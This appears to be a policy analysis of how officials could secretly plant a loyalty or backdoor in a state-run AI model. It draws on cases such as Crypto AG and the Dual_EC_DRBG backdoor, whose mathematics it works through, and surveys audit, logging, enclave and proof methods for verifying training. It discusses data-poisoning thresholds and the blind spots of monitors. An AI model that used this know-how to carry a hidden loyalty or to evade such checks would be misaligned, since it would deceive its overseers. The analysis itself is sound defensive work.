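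In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance meant to keep agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that vendors must tell agencies how they built, trained or modified a model. This information could help an agency notice a vendor's bias, but the guidance exempts national security systems. It also does not require agencies to tell anyone how they changed a model after buying it.

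Proposals to monitor AI models for disloyalty can have the same blind spot. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that US programs against insider threats mostly define an insider as a person, even though AI models now work on classified military networks. They want the government to test these models in adversarial conditions and monitor them continuously. This could catch many harmful acts, but they define misalignment as a departure from what a model's developers or deployers intended. If the head of a program has a model trained to secretly favor him, the model is doing what its deployer intended, and a monitor built on this definition could miss it.

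### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic, an AI company whose influence it distrusted. Anthropic's models were in use on classified networks, but it refused to drop its restrictions on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

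Anthropic sued. Government lawyers argued that the company might disable its model or change the model's behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the model was running on the military's own systems. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Neither court had issued a final judgment by then, and later rulings may have changed this.

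The Pentagon had a legitimate concern, because a vendor that can secretly change a model endangers anyone who depends on that model. The Pentagon could drop the vendor and defend its decision in open court. An analyst or member of Congress with the same concern about the Pentagon's own changes to a model would have no comparable remedy.

### Do rival agencies, career staff and elections make up for this?

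Parts of the executive branch often disagree. Pistillo and colleagues cite an April 2026 Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the defense secretary's blacklist. An agency willing to keep using a banned model might also report that another agency's model was giving strange answers. The June order gives the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and a civilian cybersecurity agency a role in evaluating models, so a program head who altered one could not easily control all the evaluators.

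Many career officials have served presidents of both parties and would risk prison by joining a conspiracy. Some would refuse, and an inspector general would protect some of those who complained. After an election, a new president can also read in new people and open old files. These are strong reasons to doubt that any program head could alter a model with impunity. They are weaker if the president wants the change, because voters cannot punish a change they don't know about, and the agencies, career staff and inspectors general all work for the president.

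Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and will take control in January 2027, which will test how much a hostile Congress can find out. On November 20, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), agencies must consider canceling the contracts of companies that disobey or barring them from future work.

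Private companies build most of the models the government uses, so a committee that suspected tampering could bypass the agency and ask the vendor about unusual requests. Under the new order, the White House is warned when a committee tries this. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* adds that the order extends beyond formal subpoenas and appears to cover records in the company's own files. But Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) explains that an instruction to withhold information does not displace Congress's power to issue subpoenas or punish contempt. A vendor could face penalties from either side, and the courts may take years to decide which side it should have obeyed.

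### Britain and China

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and some related work. Its nine members come from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the agencies must give the committee the information it requests, but a minister can veto the release of sensitive material. The committee has its own staff, but the act does not explicitly give it the right to examine a model's weights.

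Britain also has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge who supervises how the agencies intercept communications and use other intrusive powers. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioner, and the agencies must provide the documents and help needed for this work. The commissioner is therefore better equipped to verify a model than the US intelligence committees are. But the commissioner checks how agencies use surveillance powers, and so would examine an AI model only when an agency used it for surveillance. The UK AI Security Institute has more of the relevant expertise, but it is part of a government department, so Dillingham and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

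China has no equivalent of these bodies. The Communist Party leads the government, the courts and the legislature, and a 2024 revision of the state secrets law made its leadership over secrecy explicit. The Party does have powerful investigators. Its Central Commission for Discipline Inspection shares offices and staff with the National Supervisory Commission, and the two can detain officials for months. A separate body disciplines the armed forces. These investigators could probably obtain a program's data, code and weights more easily than a US congressional committee could. They could expose a program head who had altered a model to serve himself, but because they answer to the Party's leadership, they would have nobody to report to if the top leader had ordered the change.

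## What happened when earlier secret programs were closed to most of their own staff?

There is no known case of internal tampering with a state AI model, so the nearest evidence comes from older programs that governments closed to most of the people working on or around them. The secrets at Crypto AG and in the random number standard Dual_EC_DRBG were about technical products that outsiders relied on, while those in a US surveillance program and the CIA's secret prisons were about what officials were doing.

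### Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They had it sell weakened machines to many of its customers so that US and German codebreakers could read their messages. The fullest account is Miller (2020), *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, a Washington Post investigation based largely on a classified CIA history.

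The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, knew who owned the company and why, but most of the people who designed, built and sold the machines did not. Some engineers grew suspicious. According to Miller, Wagner fired one of them, Peter Frutiger, in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Frutiger had traveled to Damascus to deal with complaints about the machines and had apparently fixed their weakness on his own initiative.

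Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who joined the company in 1978, tested one of its machines with some colleagues and concluded that they could break the code by comparing only about 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original text. Caflisch later designed a much stronger algorithm, and the company had built it into 50 machines before the executives noticed. According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint of part of Miller's article, the company then put the weak algorithm back into the rest of the production run and sold the 50 secure machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

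Wagner eventually told a few of the engineers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was restricting its technology, and they seem to have stopped pressing him. His hint gave them an innocent explanation for what they had found. The weakened algorithms also allowed for an innocent explanation. Miller reports that they had to pass ordinary statistical tests, and that any flaw someone found had to look like a mistake. Caflisch could therefore show that a machine was weak, but not that the weakness was deliberate.

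In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for months. According to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*, the BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release, and the episode helped persuade the agency to leave the operation a year later. The CIA continued alone. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, but the company denied it and kept many of its customers. The owners liquidated the company in 2018, and the CIA history became public only in 2020.

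A Swiss parliamentary committee then spent nine months investigating what the Swiss government had known. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*, the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that the CIA was behind the company, and it later worked with the Americans to collect foreign intelligence. From 2002, Swissinfo reports, Switzerland could read messages from the manipulated machines. The service therefore knew that a Swiss company was selling altered products, but the committee found that it had not told the minister responsible for supervising it.

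### A random number standard with a possible backdoor

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. They usually stretch a little true randomness into a long stream with a pseudorandom number generator, and anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. NIST published one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, as part of a standard in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found no document from that time that named the NSA as the generator's source, though a NIST author of the standard later confirmed that the NSA had provided it.

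The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which one can add points together and multiply them by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number s. At each step it puts out a number r and replaces s with a new secret number s′, where x(·) means the first coordinate of a point:

r = x(sQ)

s′ = x(sP)

Working backward from r to s is practically impossible. But suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from r and multiply it by d:

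d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, and anyone who knows it can compute everything the generator will produce afterward. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses to recover them. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have kept d.

In October 2004, before the standard came out, John Kelsey, one of its two NIST authors, emailed to ask where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a more standard way, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered. By his account, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

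Two researchers at Certicom discovered the possible backdoor by January 2005 but apparently did not tell the standards committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the committee about it that year. NIST kept the NSA's points anyway, and any product that needed government certification had to use them.

In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference. The specification was public, so they needed no clearance or permission. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard. Dozens of commercial software libraries kept offering it until September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST then advised against using it, and removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

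The design has been proven to allow a backdoor. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen took part in an experiment in which researchers replaced P and Q with points for which they knew d. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they could then break encrypted connections made with one popular library in under three seconds, and those made with others in one to three hours.

The evidence that the NSA planted the backdoor on purpose is strong but less direct. The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. But d is not public, and nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept or used it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and did not mind if others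 chose different points. His account does not explain why Johnson could not discuss another way of generating Q.

People overlooked a change to the generator's specification even though it was published. In March 2007 NIST changed one step, which made the backdoor easier to exploit. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page maintained by a group of researchers, other cryptographers had seen that this step was important for the backdoor, but nobody in the group realized until January 2014 that NIST had added it later.

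Q attracted attention because it was a single unexplained constant in a short document. A large AI model has billions of weights, and nobody can say where any of them came from without the training records. Publishing the weights would therefore help outsiders much less than publishing the Dual_EC_DRBG specification did.

### One lawyer for a secret surveillance program

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails, including those of people in the United States, without a court order. The NSA also collected records of who had contacted whom. The program, code-named Stellarwind, was meant to find members of al-Qaeda, who would probably have changed how they communicated if they had heard of it.

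The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), written by the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of five agencies, describes how the White House controlled access. The president personally decided whether to give access to anyone who was not needed to run the program. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer with access in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, never got access and learned from the press that Yoo had worked on the program. Outside the FBI, the only other Justice Department officials with access in this period were Attorney General John Ashcroft and the intelligence lawyer James Baker.

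Baker had first come across the program by accident. TheBlaze's *Classified Report Reveals How a Government Lawyer Discovered a Secret NSA Surveillance* (2015) recounts that he noticed "strange, unattributed" language and went looking for its source. The program's results had appeared in ordinary legal work, where someone outside the compartment could see that they were out of place.

Very few lawyers had access, but many other people did. According to a leaked draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the NSA had cleared more than 500 people by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007. The 2007 total included 1,936 people at the NSA and 64 at the Justice Department.

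Those 500 people mostly relied on one another's approval. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. Ashcroft had signed the same day he first heard of it, and Yoo wrote the Justice Department's legal opinion, which his colleagues could not review. The NSA's general counsel asked to see this opinion, but the vice president's lawyer refused and instead read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. The NSA's lawyers and inspector general said this had not prevented them from overseeing the program, though the inspector general found the secrecy "odd".

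Secrecy also caused mistakes. The NSA manager who approved the interception of particular people's communications was not allowed to read the president's order defining what he could approve. An internal investigation found that such limits were a primary cause of two early violations of the order. The NSA's inspector general, Joel Brenner, took office in April 2002 but was given access to the program only four months later, as he recalls in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*.

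When Yoo left in 2003, the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to replace him as adviser on the program. Philbin then persuaded the vice president's lawyer to give access to Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Both men soon had doubts about Yoo's work. Yoo had argued that Congress had not clearly meant its 1978 surveillance law to restrict the president in wartime. But the law allows surveillance without court orders for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime. Yoo's memoranda did not mention this provision. They also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so they could not show that those activities were legal.

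Goldsmith wanted the deputy attorney general, James Comey, to help him make the case to the White House. Two White House officials "bristled" at the idea of giving Comey access to the program, according to a classified version of the Offices of Inspectors General (2009) report that the government released in part in 2015. The officials relented early in 2004, and Comey agreed with Goldsmith.

In March 2004, Comey, who was acting in Ashcroft's place while Ashcroft was in the hospital, refused to approve parts of the program. Bush renewed it without the Justice Department's approval. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and within a week Bush agreed to change some of the activities and stop others. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been approving the program under a mistaken impression of what the NSA was doing.

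The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005. The last presidential authorization expired in February 2007, but the surveillance largely continued under court orders. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than the publicly acknowledged part of the program had used. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse, but the Justice Department's inspector general judged it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to have relied on a single lawyer.

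### The CIA's secret prisons

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them with methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its study of the program. The summary counted at least 119 detainees, including 39 on whom the CIA had used what the agency called enhanced interrogation techniques. The committee's staff had read millions of pages of CIA records but had not interviewed the officers involved.

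According to the study, the CIA first told the committee's two leaders about these techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The other members learned of them on September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 detainees had entered CIA custody. The study concluded that the CIA had actively avoided or impeded congressional oversight and had given the committee inaccurate information both before and after Bush's acknowledgment.

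The CIA rejected this conclusion in a June 2013 response. It agreed that most members had learned of the program only in 2006, but said that it had briefed the leaders and that the White House had decided to limit access, as the notification rules sometimes allow. The two accounts differ mainly on who was responsible for the delay and whether the briefings were honest.

The White House also kept the details from some of its most senior officials. The study reports that the secretaries of state and defense received no briefing on the specifics until September 2003. CIA officers did not brief the agency's inspector general on the program until after a detainee died in November 2002.

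Some people inside the program objected early. In January 2003 the CIA's chief of interrogations told colleagues that he had serious reservations, wanted nothing more to do with the program and would soon retire, but it continued without him. According to the study, the program effectively ended in 2006 because of press leaks, declining cooperation from other countries, and legal and oversight concerns.

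### Which secret programs come to light?

We know about these four cases only because someone exposed them, so they are poor evidence of how often officials abuse secrecy. Leaked documents or press reports played a large part in all four. Programs whose wrongdoing nobody has discovered can't be included here, and harmless programs seldom attract an investigation.

Suppose a government has run 200 closed programs, 10 of which hid serious wrongdoing. If each of those 10 had a 40 percent chance of exposure, about 4 would now be public. If outsiders studied 1 percent of the harmless programs, about 2 of those would be public too. Two-thirds of the publicly known programs would then have hidden wrongdoing, compared with 5 percent of all 200. But the same 4 public scandals would also be consistent with a government that had run 40 bad programs and was much better at hiding them.

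Corona, the first US photographic spy satellite program, is a counterexample. The CIA and the Air Force ran it from about 1960 to 1972 and told the public that its early launches were for scientific research. They had good reason to conceal its purpose, because the Soviet Union could have hidden equipment from a camera it knew about. The government declassified the program in 1995 and released more than 800,000 photographs. Historians have written about its many early failures, but no serious abuse has come to light. Corona was also easier to check than an AI model, because analysts saw every day whether it was producing usable pictures.

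Secrecy had real security reasons in the other cases too. Crypto AG's customers would have stopped buying its machines if they had learned who owned it, and terrorists might have evaded a surveillance program they knew about. Many of the people who refused to answer questions, like the security officer in the invented AI program, probably believed they were protecting a legitimate secret.

In none of the four cases did a program's leaders alter a product to serve themselves against their own government. The CIA and the BND weakened Crypto AG's machines to spy on other countries, and the NSA, if it did plant a backdoor, presumably did so to collect intelligence. Still, Crypto AG shows that a company can sell altered products for decades while most of its own engineers don't know why the products are weak. The surveillance and detention programs are weaker analogies because they concealed a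 policy rather than a change to a product. People can usually tell what a secret policy permits once they are allowed to read it, but being allowed to examine a model may not be enough to find a change in it.

### How many new readers did it take?

| Case | Who noticed a problem | What they could examine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | A few engineers, from the 1970s | The machines and their algorithms | Press reports in the 1990s, confirmation in 2020 |
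| Dual_EC_DRBG | At least four cryptographers, by 2007 | The specification | Public warning in 2007, removal in 2014 |
| NSA surveillance | Two new Justice Department lawyers, in 2003 | The legal memoranda and how the program worked | Changes in March 2004 |
| CIA detention | Some of the program's own staff, by January 2003 | The interrogations | Public acknowledgment in 2006 |

In each case, a few people were enough to notice that something was wrong. What people knew and were allowed to read mattered much more than how many had access. More than 500 people knew about the surveillance program by June 2002, but most of them could not have found the flaws in Yoo's memoranda because they were not lawyers or had never seen the documents, and adding another 500 intelligence analysts would probably not have helped.

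Being a lawyer wasn't always enough either. Ashcroft was a lawyer and approved the program for more than two years, and NSA lawyers who had read the president's order considered it lawful. Philbin and Goldsmith differed from them in that they were new, had not approved the program before, and could compare the legal opinions with what the NSA was actually doing. One case cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

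Stopping the conduct took more people than noticing it. Goldsmith needed Comey, and the two had more influence because the FBI director was also ready to resign. Caflisch and Frutiger had no comparable power over Crypto AG. The CIA's chief of interrogations could leave his program but not end it. Shumow and Ferguson could warn publicly, but the standard survived for years because the agency responsible for it chose to keep it.

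The people who found technical or legal flaws had examined the original material, while members of Congress had mostly received briefings. The NSA gave members and their staff about 49 briefings on the surveillance program, 17 of them before the press reported on the program. Hayden said that nobody at these briefings had suggested stopping the program, although several congressional leaders later denied agreeing that it should continue.

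These cases don't show how many readers would be enough to find tampering in an AI model. If two qualified people once read the files of some other program and missed the problem, there may be no record of it. Philbin and Goldsmith could check a legal argument against a published law, and Caflisch could test whether a cipher was easy to break. Someone looking for altered training examples might have no comparable law or test to use, so two new readers would probably have a worse chance of finding the problem in a model than Philbin and Goldsmith had with Yoo's memoranda.

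## Can a model's history be checked without exposing its weights?

A reliable record of how a secret program made its model would give new readers something to compare the program's files with. Several techniques let someone check such a record without moving the weights. They can show that nobody has changed a file since a certain date, or that particular data and code produced a particular model. Someone still has to read the data, because these techniques can't show that it was trustworthy.

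Banerjee and Aarne divide defenses against tampering into four approaches. Infrastructure security keeps people from making unauthorized changes and records the changes they do make. Data auditing looks for poisoned training examples and tracks where the data came from. Model auditing examines the model itself. AI control assumes that a model may be compromised and limits the damage, for example by monitoring its outputs and reasoning, giving it narrow tasks and isolating it from other systems. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped and want developers to combine them.

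AI control could catch a harmful act even if nobody knew how the model came to commit it, but in a state program, the program's controllers would normally run the monitor. With a record of the model's history, by contrast, people outside the program can hold part of the evidence.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a standard hash function, always produces 64 characters, even for a terabyte of weights. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single weight also produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make a second file with the same code.

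Forethought recommends hashing a model's weights immediately after training, saving the hash in several safe places and regularly checking that the weights still match it. An inspector general could keep the 64-character hash in her office and ask for a new hash of the deployed model a year later. If the two matched, nobody would have changed the weights in between. She would learn nothing about the weights themselves, and a spy who stole the hash could use it only to recognize a copy of the same model.

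The method is decades old and takes little computation, but the inspector has to trust whoever computes the second hash, because a dishonest administrator could repeat the first one. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer to run the check through a hardware-enforced channel. They also want security standards to cover the model's standing instructions, which the hash leaves out.

A fingerprint shows nothing about what happened before someone took it. In the invented program with 2,000 staff, the head's altered examples would have shaped the weights by the end of training. A fingerprint taken then would match for as long as the program used the altered model. Hashing the weights earlier doesn't solve this on its own, because training changes them at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with.

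### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

To cover the training itself, a program can record every batch of data, version of the code and checkpoint in an append-only log, which people can add to but not edit. In the simplest version, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash. If eₙ is the latest entry and H is the hash function, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

Changing the third entry changes h₃ and every hash after it. The program could send the latest hash to a judge, an inspector general and a congressional committee every evening. It could then no longer rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the hashes all three hold.

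*Atlas* (2025) describes a more elaborate system for commercial AI, in which software signs a record of each change to data, code or models and submits it to a shared log. The log uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Showing that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

Outsiders who hold the hashes can see when the log grew but not what it contains. A spy might learn from this how often the program trains models. A spy could also guess the text of a document, hash it and look for a match, so the program should add random characters to each entry before hashing it.

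The program has to start the log before training begins, because nobody can normally reconstruct a training run's history afterward (*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026). For the data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that physically can be written to only once, and copies in different places. To save space, the system in *SciCheck* (2026) records one combined hash for all the checkpoints from each pass through the data, and keeps only the segments that a verifier later selects for checking.

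An append-only log can preserve false entries and omit training runs altogether. As a partial remedy, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests accounting for nearly all the significant work that a data center's chips do. A deployed model that matched none of the recorded runs would then attract attention.

### Two-person approval and code review

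Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to authorize every change to the training data or data filters, and every deployment of a new model. Computers can enforce this by rejecting any change or deployment that lacks digital signatures from two people. The method is mature, and many companies already use something like it for payments and software. But each approver has to see the proposed change, so requiring a second approver gives spies another person to recruit.

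Forethought recommends separate teams, code review by several people, and strict access controls, and insists that all of these hold against even the most senior insiders. An ordinary company system would probably fail this test, because it usually has an administrator who can override the rules and who takes orders from management. In a state program, at least one of the two signatures would have to come from someone the program's head could not dismiss, and no administrator could have the power to override the signature requirement.

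Forethought would test the controls by having a team try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. For a state program, the test could include a fake order from the head. Forethought accepts that many of these measures slow research and that a determined leader might remove them, but it thinks removal becomes harder once people are used to the controls and understand the reasons for them.

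A code review would probably not have exposed the head of the invented program, because the normal training code would have loaded the altered examples like any other file. A reviewer would have seen only an instruction to load a file from a compartment they could not enter.

### Repeating part of the training

A verifier can check a log by loading an old checkpoint, running the recorded data through the recorded code and seeing whether the result matches the next checkpoint. An early method called proof-of-learning works this way. According to *SciCheck*, later researchers showed that a cheat could fake a log that passed this check with less computation than honest training takes.

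Honest repetitions also differ slightly, because computers round numbers after each addition. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, since it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so a verifier who sees a small discrepancy can't be sure whether rounding or tampering caused it.

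*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed these discrepancies by fixing the order of every sum, the rounding rules and the random numbers. Anyone can repeat any step of the model's training on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. Many auditors can divide the steps among themselves, and a single hash represents the whole run. The researchers published all the data and code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, which a state could not do, but inspectors could use the same method inside a sealed facility. Since the result doesn't depend on the brand of chip, they could even bring their own computer, as long as it never left.

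*Verde* (2025) uses the same kind of reproducible operations to settle disputes. Several parties run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the disagreement to one step and then to one mathematical operation. This works only if at least one party is honest. For a state, each additional party would also give spies another place to steal the weights and data.

Inspectors with little time would have to repeat a random sample of steps. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with a probability of

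1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would detect this with 96 percent confidence. But a tamperer might need to falsify far fewer records. If only 5 out of 100,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 15 percent chance of finding one.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore adds a quick check at every step. The system compresses the weights by combining them in a fixed, random way, then records a hash of the result in a signed log. Changing only a few weights would alter the compressed result. A change designed to preserve it would have to affect many weights, so random repetitions of the training would detect it more easily.

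This system also lets a verifier check whether a particular document was in the training data. This can catch a researcher who trained a model on the test questions, but it would be dangerous for an intelligence agency, because a foreign service could submit one of its own secret cables and learn whether the agency had intercepted it. The verifier also has to trust a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter this program, which may be reasonable for most academic researchers but not for a state that employs professional codebreakers.

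Repeating the training would expose the head's altered examples only if they were missing from the log. If the log included them, an exact repetition would produce the same altered model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that verifying training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

Nobody can read all the data for a large pre-training run. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that even if a filter removed 99.9 percent of the poisoned text from a collection of 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments, an attacker could still plant a backdoor by poisoning 0.00029 percent of the collection. The smaller post-training set is much easier to check. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad examples to test whether the filters still catch them. A program could test its human reviewers the same way.

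### Inspectors who take out only a verdict

Auditors can read the data and examine the weights inside the program's own secure building, then leave with only a conclusion. A statement that they found no undeclared data would be almost useless to a spy. A detailed description of a fault might reveal how the model works, so a security officer would want to edit it and might remove the most important part. The auditors and the program could agree beforehand on a short form that the auditors fill in and nobody else may change.

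Outsiders can't check the auditors' reasoning from such a form. They have to trust the auditors' competence and honesty, as well as the computers and files the program gave the auditors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing two methods from nuclear inspectors, who have long dealt with similar problems. Cameras built to reveal tampering would watch the equipment, and inspectors would compare the building with its declared design to rule out hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers rerunning some of a data center's work in a second data center that both sides trust, but calls such a facility "a tall order". These proposals are for rival states, whereas inspectors from the same government could use the state's existing secure buildings and clearances. They should therefore have less trouble protecting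 the secrets, though they would still need to stop the head from choosing what they see.

Hardware can perform some of the inspectors' checks. An enclave is an isolated area of a computer whose memory even the machine's administrators cannot read. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the code it started with. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the signature relies on a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The checker sends a fresh random number for the enclave to include in the statement, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

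In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to test a model without showing it to the auditor. The developer sends the enclave the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result with an attestation that links the result to hashes of the weights and tests. Users can later receive an attestation that their answers come from the tested model.

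The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for a version of the same model on a graphics chip. At that speed, 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would take one machine about four months instead of a little over a day. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version using graphics chips with enclaves to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. When they wrote, an enclave could not combine several of these chips, which ruled out the largest models.

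They ran only ordinary benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that an enclave can overcome the weaknesses of testing from outside. In principle, an enclave could also search the training data or examine the model's internal activity. A program would want to read the auditor's code first, because malicious code could hide pieces of the weights in the result. But a program head who reads the tests could train the model to pass them. To prevent this, the program could give the auditor a hash of the weights before receiving the test code. Any later change to the weights would alter the hash.

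### Proofs that reveal almost nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a person can prove to a color-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ in color. The friend hides the balls, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The person then says whether they were swapped. If they repeat this twenty times, someone who was only guessing would get every answer right about once in a million attempts. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

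Cryptographers can apply the same principle to computations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that an answer came from a particular model, that each training step used particular data and weights, and that a model or its training has some chosen property. These proofs rely on a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. A checker needs to trust the mathematics and the software that verifies the proof, but not the program's computers.

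Proving every training step has been very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed almost 15 minutes for one step of a network with 10 million parameters. Newer systems concentrate on fine-tuning, which can leave the original model fixed and train only a small addition. *VeriLoRA* (2025) produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. At the speed of its slowest example, including the time to make the commitments, a thousand steps would take about nine days. A state that adapts a finished model could accept that delay, but the proof would not cover how the original developer trained the model.

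*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to a data set that an authority has signed, rather than proving each step. This shows a hospital user, for example, that a model learned from approved medical data. It would be much less useful against the head of the invented program, who could sign the altered data as approved.

Liang and colleagues do not try to prove how training happened. They prove how a finished model scores on texts that an auditor selects:

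v = L(f_θ(S)).

Here θ stands for the secret weights, S for the auditor's texts, f_θ(S) for the model's response to them, L for the scoring rule and v for the score. The auditor first chooses the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The program then commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the texts. Finally, the program calculates v and proves that it used the committed weights, so it cannot change the model to suit the texts.

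An auditor could use this to look for favoritism, for example by comparing two sets of texts that make the same criticism in the same words, one about the head of the program and the other about a different official. If the model found the criticism much less likely when it concerned the head, the scores would differ. Swapping names also helped the auditors in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, but an auditor here would also have to guess what activates the loyalty. At the speed Liang and colleagues estimate for their largest model, 10,000 short texts would take about 15 days on one graphics chip.

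They got their estimates by adding up the times for separate operations on artificial data, so a complete audit of a real model might take longer. They also warn that a good score doesn't establish anything more general about a model's safety or origin. The score itself can leak information, because an unusually good result on one text suggests that the model was trained on it. A spy among the auditors could use this to look for intercepted documents in the training data.

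| Method | Largest model shown | Measured cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in an enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip | The hardware maker |
| Repeated training with a referee (*Verde*) | About 1 billion | Around 60 percent extra for reproducible operations, and at least two full runs | The referee and at least one trainer |
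| A signed log with random repetitions (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory | The program that signs the log |
| Proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion | Up to about 4 minutes to prove, excluding commitments, and 3.9 terabytes of memory | The mathematics, and whoever approved the data |
| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | An estimated 131 seconds to prove, and under half a second to check | The mathematics, and the auditor's choice of texts |

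### A complete log that no outsider may read

A program could keep a perfect log and give a court its latest hash every day, yet refuse to let anyone outside, including the court, read the entries. The court could still detect later changes, and a future president or inspector could open the log and know that nobody had altered it after the hashes were filed. That might deter a leader who expects to lose power someday, but it would do little for people who have to rely on the model now.

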